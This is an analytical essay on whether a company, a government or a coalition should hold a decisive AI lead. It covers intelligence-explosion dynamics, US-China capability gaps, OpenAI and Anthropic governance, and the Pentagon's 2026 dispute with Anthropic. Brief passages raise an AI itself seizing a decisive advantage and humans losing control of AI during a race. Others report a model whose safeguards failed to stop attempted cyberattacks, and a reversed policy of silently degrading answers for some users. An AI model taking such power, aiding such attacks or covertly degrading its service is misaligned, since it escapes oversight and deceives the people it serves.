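# Which actor should hold a decisive AI lead: a company, a national government or a coalition

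## What a decisive AI lead is and who is ahead now

A decisive AI lead is an advantage in artificial intelligence (AI) so large that its holder could prevail over all rivals, including states. As far as outsiders can tell, no company or government has one today. People are asking now who should hold such a lead because a few companies are trying to build systems that might confer one, and because nobody could impose terms on its holder afterwards. The usual candidates are a private company, a national government, a mixture of the two, a coalition of democracies, and a body open to all countries.

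Much of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid progress that would occur once AI does most of the work of improving AI, and it could lead from AGI to superintelligence quickly. The companies that train the most capable models are called frontier labs. A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called model weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for the training.

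### How a few months could become decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called it a "decisive strategic advantage". Contributors to the encyclopedia on the EA Forum, a discussion site, define it as strategic superiority sufficient for complete world domination. They add that it depends on the period, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. The ability to do enormous harm is not sufficient either, so an attack that destroyed both civilization and the attacker would not qualify.

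*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a review of Bostrom's book, reconstructs his argument that superintelligence will likely arrive within decades to centuries, and that some superintelligent agent will then probably gain an advantage no power on Earth could resist. That agent may be the AI itself. Disputes over who should lead usually treat a company or a state as the one with the advantage, which assumes that the AI does what its developer wants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the failure of that assumption as a separate danger, because humanity as a whole could lose control of AI during a race, and then no company or state would have won.

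A lead of months could become decisive if AI starts to speed up AI research, though it would be too small at a steady pace of progress. Suppose lab A is six months ahead of lab B and both advance at the same speed. Then A's AI becomes able to do the research, and A's progress becomes ten times faster, a figure chosen purely for illustration. B needs another six months to reach the same point. In that time, A makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. B is still six months behind on the calendar, but the gap in capability is ten times what it was, and it grows further if each better generation of AI speeds up research again.

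The tenfold figure is invented, but the mechanism has some support. According to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* by METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, in some economic models automated AI research would compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. It remains unclear whether the feedback would be strong enough to sustain itself, and METR researchers were still discussing how to model it in July 2026. They also judged it plausible that AI more than doubles what Anthropic's researchers achieve. That is far less than tenfold, and doubling researchers' output may not double the pace of progress, because experiments also require computing power.

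A decisive lead also requires turning capability into power, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects arguments that this is possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that if an intelligence explosion is rapid, only months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. On this view, the leader's AI would design new weapons and automate key industries. Production would grow so much that robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Beyond some threshold, the leader could hold or extend its advantage indefinitely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has likewise suggested that a company or country could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

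### Whether better models bring dominance

A country with slightly worse AI might still come out ahead if it has more factories and energy, stronger alliances, and firms and armed forces that adopt AI faster. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) illustrates the point about adoption with the Industrial Revolution, whose technologies spread gradually through economies. If AI spreads the same way, a decisive military advantage could go to a state that is better at spreading its use rather than to the one that leads in developing it. This is relevant to China, whose developers focus more on practical applications and less on attempts at AGI, as Gul (2026) observes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

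*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a different objection, that very advanced AI might well give a decisive advantage over a rival with today's AI but none over a rival one step behind. It suggests that if capability were measured in numbered levels, a leader might have to be at level 30 while its competitors are still at level 15. Nuclear weapons raise the requirement further, because a state that can still retaliate with a handful of warheads can deter an opponent with much better AI. The lead would have to be large enough, and come quickly enough, to undermine that deterrence.

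Those who think a decisive lead is possible reply that this inventory of factories and missiles covers only the present. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes superintelligence as a way to fast-track all future military innovation, rather than as one more weapon. Under what it calls "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, for instance because AI could locate every mobile missile launcher. A decisive lead may also be possible without new weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which opposes racing for such an advantage, considers mass persuasion and AI that can replace human workers one for one. Such AI could give its developer an economic advantage large enough to potentially convert into stable control.

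Both sides agree that superintelligence would be powerful, but they disagree about how long it would take to turn it into a decisive advantage and what rivals would do in the meantime. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that governments can interfere with a project they see heading for military dominance, and *Superintelligence Strategy* expects some leaders to consider preventive action while they still can. The source of the acceleration also matters, because better software can run on existing computers almost at once, while an intelligence explosion that depends on new chips needs new factories, which are slow to build and hard to hide.

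If these arguments are right, a few months' lead is far from decisive at the present pace but might be decisive at the start of an intelligence explosion. Nobody can say with confidence in advance which situation they are in, and that uncertainty is enough to make it matter who the leader answers to. Even subnuclear dominance, the lesser outcome, would give a company's board or a president an extraordinary amount of power.

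### The position in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, lead in AI. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, which also build their own models, are behind them in the United States. Gul counts dozens of developers in China, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, technology giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and even Meituan, a food-delivery company that trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. So the nearest rivals of each leading American lab are other American labs, and the country's lead over China is easier to establish than any one company's lead over the other American labs.

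The best recent figure for that lead from a public body is four to seven months, from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government. As NDTV reported in 2026, the institute compared the leading Chinese open-weight models, whose developers release the weights for others to run, with American models whose weights are private. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as frontier models that had come out four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

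Other estimates are similar. In May 2026 the US government's testing center, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the frontier, based on nine benchmarks. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months in its own technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Council added that the real gap might be widening as American firms use AI to speed up work on their next models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capabilities, found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months and always by at least four.

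Who is ahead also depends on the task. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's front-end coding tests, prompting headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it behind the strongest American models at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. It never gained full control of the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Percentage gaps in benchmark scores are even less informative. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, but that figure can't be converted into months, and near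 the top of a test a few points can hide a large difference in ability.

New American restrictions may lengthen the lag. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses when Chinese companies seek large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips in data centers abroad. American labs have also become better at blocking distillation, the training of one model on the answers of a stronger one. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites sources who said that Z.ai's next flagship had missed its November date and might slip into 2027, and that Moonshot could need a year or more between major releases instead of six months. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) puts the upper end of the possible lag at nine months.

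Because Chinese labs depend on distillation, the lag is a poor guide to what China could do alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. A follower that learns from the leader's products can stay close behind without being able to overtake. The gap in computing power also suggests that overtaking would be hard. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing power in a year than two of the better-known Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. If AI systems come to do the research, the number of them a lab can run will depend on its chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that the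 real American advantage was total computing capacity rather than benchmark scores.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Anthropic and OpenAI have far more powerful models in-house, according to more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article also reports that an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. By the same account, no internal model yet far surpasses human intellect in virtually every field, so none is a superintelligence. The public figures probably understate the American lead, although Chinese labs may have unreleased models too and nobody has published a comparison of the two sets. Keeping a model in-house also prevents competitors from distilling it, because they can't collect its answers.

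### Many developers or one

When many developers are at the frontier, each has reason to fear falling behind, and so to race, developing faster and with less care. A race between states adds military risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that it would encourage governments to automate nuclear decision-making and leave them unsure who was gaining on whom. Having many developers also leads to proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to many actors, some of them hostile or careless. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an example. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and in one of ten attempts it completed the whole simulated network attack. Moonshot had already announced that it would publish the weights, and published weights cannot be recalled.

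Centralization, which means cutting the number of frontier projects to one, would ease both problems but concentrate power, leaving so much capability in a few hands that others could no longer check them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the result between states as a move from anarchy to hierarchy. Within a country, a leader whose AI can do the work of officials and soldiers needs their consent less. The tradeoff is inexact, because a single American project might still race against China, and three labs that keep their best models in-house already concentrate a good deal of power, even when they compete hard with one another.

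### Four roles and six yardsticks

Saying that a government or a company should "have" the lead doesn't specify whether it would own, build, direct or supervise the AI project. The owner holds the shares or the legal title and has a claim on the profits. The builder employs the researchers and trains the models. The director decides what to train, when to release it and what the AI may do. The supervisor is outside the project and has the right to inspect it and the power to forbid or halt work. In nuclear power, investors often own the station, engineering contractors build it, the operator's managers direct it and a state regulator supervises it.

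A state could buy a large stake in an AI lab without directing its work, or give orders to a lab in which it owns no shares. Anthropic gained new owners when it went public in 2026, but a listing does not by itself change who trains the models or decides how they are used. Two plans called "public control" may therefore have little in common.

Six yardsticks help in judging any of the candidates:

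- Safety: whether the project would take the time and care to keep its AI under human control, even when that is costly.
- Protection against theft: how well it could guard its model weights and research secrets from spies and criminals.
- Resistance to abuse of power: whether anyone could stop the people in charge from using the AI against citizens, competitors or other countries.
- Legitimacy: whether those who must live with the project's decisions have a say in them, or at least grounds to accept them.
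- Speed: how fast the project could advance. People who fear a hostile rival count speed as a merit, while people who fear losing control of AI would rather have a leader that can afford to slow down.
- Political feasibility: whether the companies and governments that now hold the chips, the staff and the legal authority would agree to the arrangement, and do so in time.

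## A private company in the lead

Unless a government steps in, a company will be the first to hold a decisive AI lead, because companies have the best models and employ the people who build them. Such a company is private only in that no state owns it, and its shares may trade publicly. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but the buyers gained almost no say in running the company.

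### The case for a company

Companies already have working teams, so any plan to put someone else in the lead has to either persuade those people to move or take over their employer. Governments would struggle to match the pay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, mentions Anthropic advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and competitors offering top engineers eight or nine figures. Companies can also raise far more money than charities. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, as a nonprofit, collected less than $45 million from co-founder Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Anthropic's listing alone brought in roughly 600 times as much.

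A company has no army, police, courts or power to tax. A president could combine a decisive AI lead with all of these, whereas a company would start with only its AI and would still depend on the state for permits, power lines and contract enforcement. The state can sue the company, regulate it or shut it out of government work, as the Pentagon has tried to do with Anthropic. Rival labs a few months behind can take its customers and staff. If a company controls the best AI and the state controls the armed forces and police, each has a reason to watch the other. This is probably the best point in a company's favor on resistance to abuse of power.

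A private company also has to sell something. Its customers can use a model for medical research, ordinary business or defending their own networks, so some of the capability spreads beyond the lab. A secret state project would have no commercial reason to share anything. But customers benefit only as long as the company would rather sell access than keep the model to itself, and the leading labs already keep their strongest models in-house.

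### The race to the top

Dario Amodei has made the best-known argument for having a careful company at the front. He founded Anthropic in 2021 with six other former OpenAI researchers, and Dubach's *Two Anthropics* divides their thesis into two parts. The first is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded labs take part, so those labs should stay at the frontier. The second is that, once there, they can get companies to compete on safety and so raise their rivals' standards.

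In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) starts from the premise that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can inspect them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. One company can therefore lower the total risk if it changes how the others behave. Other labs can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract talented people, which encourages competitors to match those practices. Publishing detailed analyses of the risks also helps the public oversee the industry better.

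Amodei's main example of a race to the top is hiring. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media, and thinks people underestimate them because nobody coordinates them. In his view, Anthropic's existence should make the overall risk lower than it would otherwise have been. He rejects the reading that a race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

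Amodei admits that this strategy involves a tension. A follower can have some influence through the race to the top, but a leader has more, so the company has to stay near the front for its example to count. Staying there also speeds up the whole field, which leaves everyone less time to make AI safe. He concedes that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension but argues that its record supports the strategy, because it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

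It is very hard to establish whether the pull on rivals outweighs the acceleration, since nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic in it. The hiring story comes from an interested party and concerns practices that help with recruitment, which rivals would have some reason to copy anyway. A lab gives up much more by slowing down, and there the argument has fared worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that preceded Part 2, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that labs must improve their models more slowly. Anthropic committed to only one of his three steps, giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The other two were coordination among labs in democratic countries, which would in some cases need government support to be legal, and coordination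 with authoritarian states.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares, reports that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Other than hosting the evaluators, Anthropic will limit its pace only if the whole industry does. So a company with a narrow lead can set an example in what it publishes and how it tests, but by Anthropic's account it can't slow down alone without losing to its rivals. Amodei seems to have drawn much the same conclusion, since his November essay outlines legislation that would bind every frontier lab.

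### Executives whom no voter chose

Dave Karpf, a political scientist at George Washington University, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks he shouldn't set the pace of AI. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race while Amodei, its chief executive, warned against racing. The company was also preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. In Karpf's view, all the proposals in the September essay benefit Anthropic, which would be free to revise them when they got in its way. For instance, requiring the testing that Anthropic already does would cost it little and its competitors more.

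Karpf's most specific criticism is of the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, whereas the lab would invite its evaluators. Karpf also asks who would pay them. If they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn, they would eventually apply for jobs there. If they earned as much, the money would come from people with a stake in the company. He thinks the result would resemble the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop its fraud. Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator, but Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

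The charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself holds up less well, because he had already called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier labs in his September essay, and he asks for legislation in his November essay. But the point about enforcement still holds, because Anthropic's decision to give evaluators access is voluntary until a law passes.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, worries about private companies deciding who may work with AI at all. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he describes an Anthropic policy that could silently make its product's answers worse when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed course after researchers objected that it was altering the model's behavior without telling anyone. Konwinski is still concerned because the company had assumed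 that the decision was its to make. He thinks many of the people who run the labs are thoughtful, but that good intentions are no substitute for a system of government.

Konwinski's remedy is a research commons, in which universities, companies and public funders would pool enough computing power for independent scientists to work near the frontier. He compares it with the internet, which stayed open because a few people made its basic protocols free for anyone to build on. He argues that a commons would also improve safety, because medicine and aviation became safer when outsiders could find and report mistakes. He grants that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest labs. It therefore couldn't prevent a company from getting a decisive lead, although it might train people who could recognize one. Wider access to frontier models also brings back the problem of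 proliferation. The comparison with the internet is weak on this point because frontier models, unlike protocols, can be asked to plan a cyberattack.

Investors are another worry, though their influence is less direct than critics sometimes suggest. Holders of Anthropic's ordinary shares can be outvoted on everything. But the company has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power and had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, so it has to keep growing or raising money. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, as saying that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She wonders whether American labs will loosen their models' safeguards as competition grows from Chinese models that will probably answer anything.

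Labs are also poorly placed to resist spies. A 2024 RAND report on securing model weights defined five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. It judged that this level was not yet achievable and would require help from government security agencies. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its employees but not the public or the FBI, and The New York Times reported the breach a year later. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files while secretly working with Chinese companies. Labs have tightened their defenses since then, but the security standard that Anthropic applied to its strongest models in May 2025 explicitly did not aim to protect against state programs that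 target the company with novel attacks or recruited insiders.

A company that is six months ahead but can't protect its model weights from a hostile state is, in effect, also doing that state's research. Government agencies have lost secrets too, and a government could help guard a lab without owning it, so weak security is a stronger argument for government help than for government ownership.

### What the founders of OpenAI feared

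The people who started OpenAI shared many of these worries, and litigation between them has made their private emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins in May 2015, when Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. A month later he proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

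In 2016 Musk wrote that he and his cofounders had created OpenAI because the power of AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person. He was thinking above all of DeepMind, Google's AI lab. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he feared that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Greg Brockman, another founder, told a journalist's fact checker that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. Defenders of private labs now make the same argument for competition, and it depends on nobody having a decisive lead.

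By 2017 the founders had the same suspicion of one another. They were discussing how to restructure OpenAI to raise more money, and Musk wanted to be its chief executive and a major shareholder. Ilya Sutskever, the lab's leading scientist, emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman on September 20, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their warning that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but they had concluded from the negotiation that it was extremely important to him. They also had doubts about Altman and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk called the email the final straw and told them to go off on their own or continue as a nonprofit.

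The emails are a selection, because each side in a lawsuit releases the documents that help it. They are still better evidence than speeches, because the writers were trying to persuade each other rather than the public. Everyone in the exchange feared that one person would control AGI, and each tended to see the danger in somebody else. They did not find a structure they all trusted. Altman's panel of five would have given a small group of unelected people the final word on how to use AGI, which is hard to distinguish from what they accused DeepMind of wanting.

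### OpenAI's charter and its board

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The clause addresses racing when it would be most dangerous. If the second-place lab is going to give up and help, the leader can slow down for safety without losing.

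The clause is weak because OpenAI alone decides whether its conditions hold. No outsider can overrule OpenAI's judgment of a rival's values or of how close that rival is to AGI, and the charter provides no penalty for ignoring the promise. OpenAI's founders started the lab because they distrusted the one that was then ahead, so there was little reason to expect them to certify a competitor's values later. In 2026 OpenAI was competing as hard as ever with Anthropic and Google. If it did honor the clause, two of the strongest labs would become one project, which would reduce racing by concentrating power, and antitrust law might not allow it.

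The nonprofit board had more power, at least on paper. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped its investors' returns and gave control of it to the nonprofit's directors, who owed a duty to the mission rather than to shareholders. The directors could dismiss the chief executive and chose their own successors. Employees and investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat.

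On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no details, and Microsoft found out only minutes before the public. Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned the same day. Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to join them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

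Nobody had legally overruled the directors. They gave way because OpenAI's value lay in its staff, who could quit, and a company with plenty of computing power was ready to hire them. Many employees also had money at stake in a pending sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A board with a clear public explanation might have won. A law firm that later reviewed the affair attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. The crisis showed that this board couldn't remove a popular chief executive. It didn't test whether the board could stop a dangerous model, but a board that can't remove a chief executive would probably have trouble stopping a model too.

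At the end of 2024, OpenAI planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both had authority over its charitable assets. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the caps on returns and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent.

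Formally, the foundation can still overrule the company. It appoints every director and can replace them at any time, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. But all but one of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also joined the company's board, so in practice the check depends on people who hold both jobs. The structure has not faced a crisis like the one in 2023, but it has survived a lawsuit in which Musk sought Altman's removal, among other changes. A jury ruled in OpenAI's favor in May 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Two elected state officials who could have blocked a transaction got the clearest result of anyone who has tried to hold OpenAI to its original purpose.

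### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it added a separate trust to keep its board from drifting toward profit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who advised on the design, describes a group of experts who would gain the power over time to elect a majority of the directors. Anthropic gave the trust five members, who have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

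Anthropic's share structure, set out in October 2026 before its listing, gives the trust and the founders different kinds of power. The table draws on *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Share class | Who holds it | What it decides | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
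| A | The public, the founders and others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the directors whom the trust doesn't pick | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
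| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven together hold roughly a tenth of the company and slightly more than half of the general vote. Unless most of them agree on how to vote the founders' share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders, which leaves the decision to ordinary investors. The founders' share disappears once the number of founders in the arrangement has been below three for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

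The trust can replace the directors it has chosen, and those directors can replace the chief executive if they agree. It cannot give orders about a model. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. The OpenAI crisis suggests that this limit is important. In 2023 OpenAI's staff and its dismissed chief executive had to threaten to destroy the company to defeat the board, whereas their counterparts at Anthropic would have a legal way to overrule the trust. This power would also protect Anthropic from trustees who behaved foolishly, which is presumably why it exists.

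The public has seen little of the trust's rules. Shortly before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under provisions that Anthropic had not disclosed. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, adds that Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that the trustees' directors could object. Outsiders can't judge how strong this check is without seeing the agreement that defines it.

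The trust has also been slow to fill seats. Pasricha reports in *The People With Power at AI Pioneer Anthropic* that it controlled one of five seats at one stage. Its appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, was joining the board. A month later Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, resigned, and his seat was still empty in early October, as loops observed. For about five months, the trust therefore had a majority of the seats, but its appointees were only three of the six directors. Under the company's rules at the time, Dario Amodei could break most ties.

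The trustees in late October were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was vacant. Mowshowitz considers this a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Nobody has yet seen it oppose the founders on something that mattered to them.

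The duty to consider the public benefit is weaker still, because the directors decide how to weigh it and, under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it. The duty does allow directors to refuse money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that Twitter's directors could hardly have turned down Musk's very high offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered whether he was the right one. That freedom might be valuable if someone made a very high offer for a lab close to a decisive lead, provided the directors wanted to use it.

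### Competition once the lead is decisive

A lab that sells a worse product soon loses business to its competitors. Anthropic's revenue, for example, grew by 45 percent over the third quarter of 2026, which counted as a disappointment, and Mowshowitz connects the slowdown with customers' dislike of several Anthropic models and with the strength of OpenAI's Astra. But customers mostly reward capability, price and convenience, so competition corrects a company that moves too slowly much more reliably than one that takes reckless risks.

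Even this discipline works only if customers can switch to a rival of similar capability. In the earlier illustration, lab A ended up years ahead of lab B. A customer who left A in protest would have to accept a far worse product, and might have to compete against firms that had stayed. A might not need customers at all if it could earn more by using its AI itself, for instance to trade, design drugs or write the software it now helps others write.

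Employees would also lose leverage. OpenAI's staff got their way in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. Once AI systems do most of the research, a lab could lose 700 people and keep going, particularly if the few who control its computers stay. Amodei's race to the top would weaken too, since it depends on recruits and customers who can choose between labs of comparable quality. A company far ahead could still set a good example, but would face no pressure to match one set by a competitor.

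Suppliers and lenders would probably keep their influence for longer. An intelligence explosion requires enormous computing power, and a lab whose commitments are several times its cash can't simply stop paying for it. Chip makers, data center owners and electricity companies could slow the lab down, either on their own or on a government's instructions. But they would have to know that something unusual was happening, and a company in the early months of a decisive lead would have good commercial reasons to say nothing.

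If the acceleration is modest, competition will continue to constrain the leader. Any other conditions on the leader would have to be in place before anyone knew how large the acceleration would be. The attorneys general got terms from OpenAI in 2025 because it needed their consent to restructure, but a company with a decisive lead could go ahead without asking.

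## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over who decides how a model is used

In 2026 the US government twice used its power over companies against Anthropic. In the spring it shut the company out of military work because Anthropic would not let the armed forces use Claude, its AI model, for every lawful purpose. In June it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two strongest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Two courts have ruled on the military dispute and reached opposite results, partly because they applied different laws.

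### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts, describes a good working relationship until early 2026. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and launch a strike on its own. These prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing them.

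In the fall of 2025, the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake could be. Part of his argument about surveillance was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect people less than it seemed to. For instance, an agency that lawfully holds scattered records about people could use AI to combine them into a profile of every citizen.

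In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI. The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, by US forces on January 3 added to the mistrust. Press reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense software company, about the role of its own technology in the operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, as writing that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use of its technology in the operation.

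On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and would never give any of them a veto over it. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might make it supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defense. The two threats are hard to believe together, because the government would be calling Anthropic a security risk while treating it as an essential supplier.

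Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose that boycott.

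### What the designation does in law

Designating a company as a supply-chain risk lets an agency keep the company's products out of government systems without the usual procedure for banning a contractor. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on two laws. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received one before.

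| | Section 3252 (2011) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| What it allows | Excluding a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems | Barring an agency's contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
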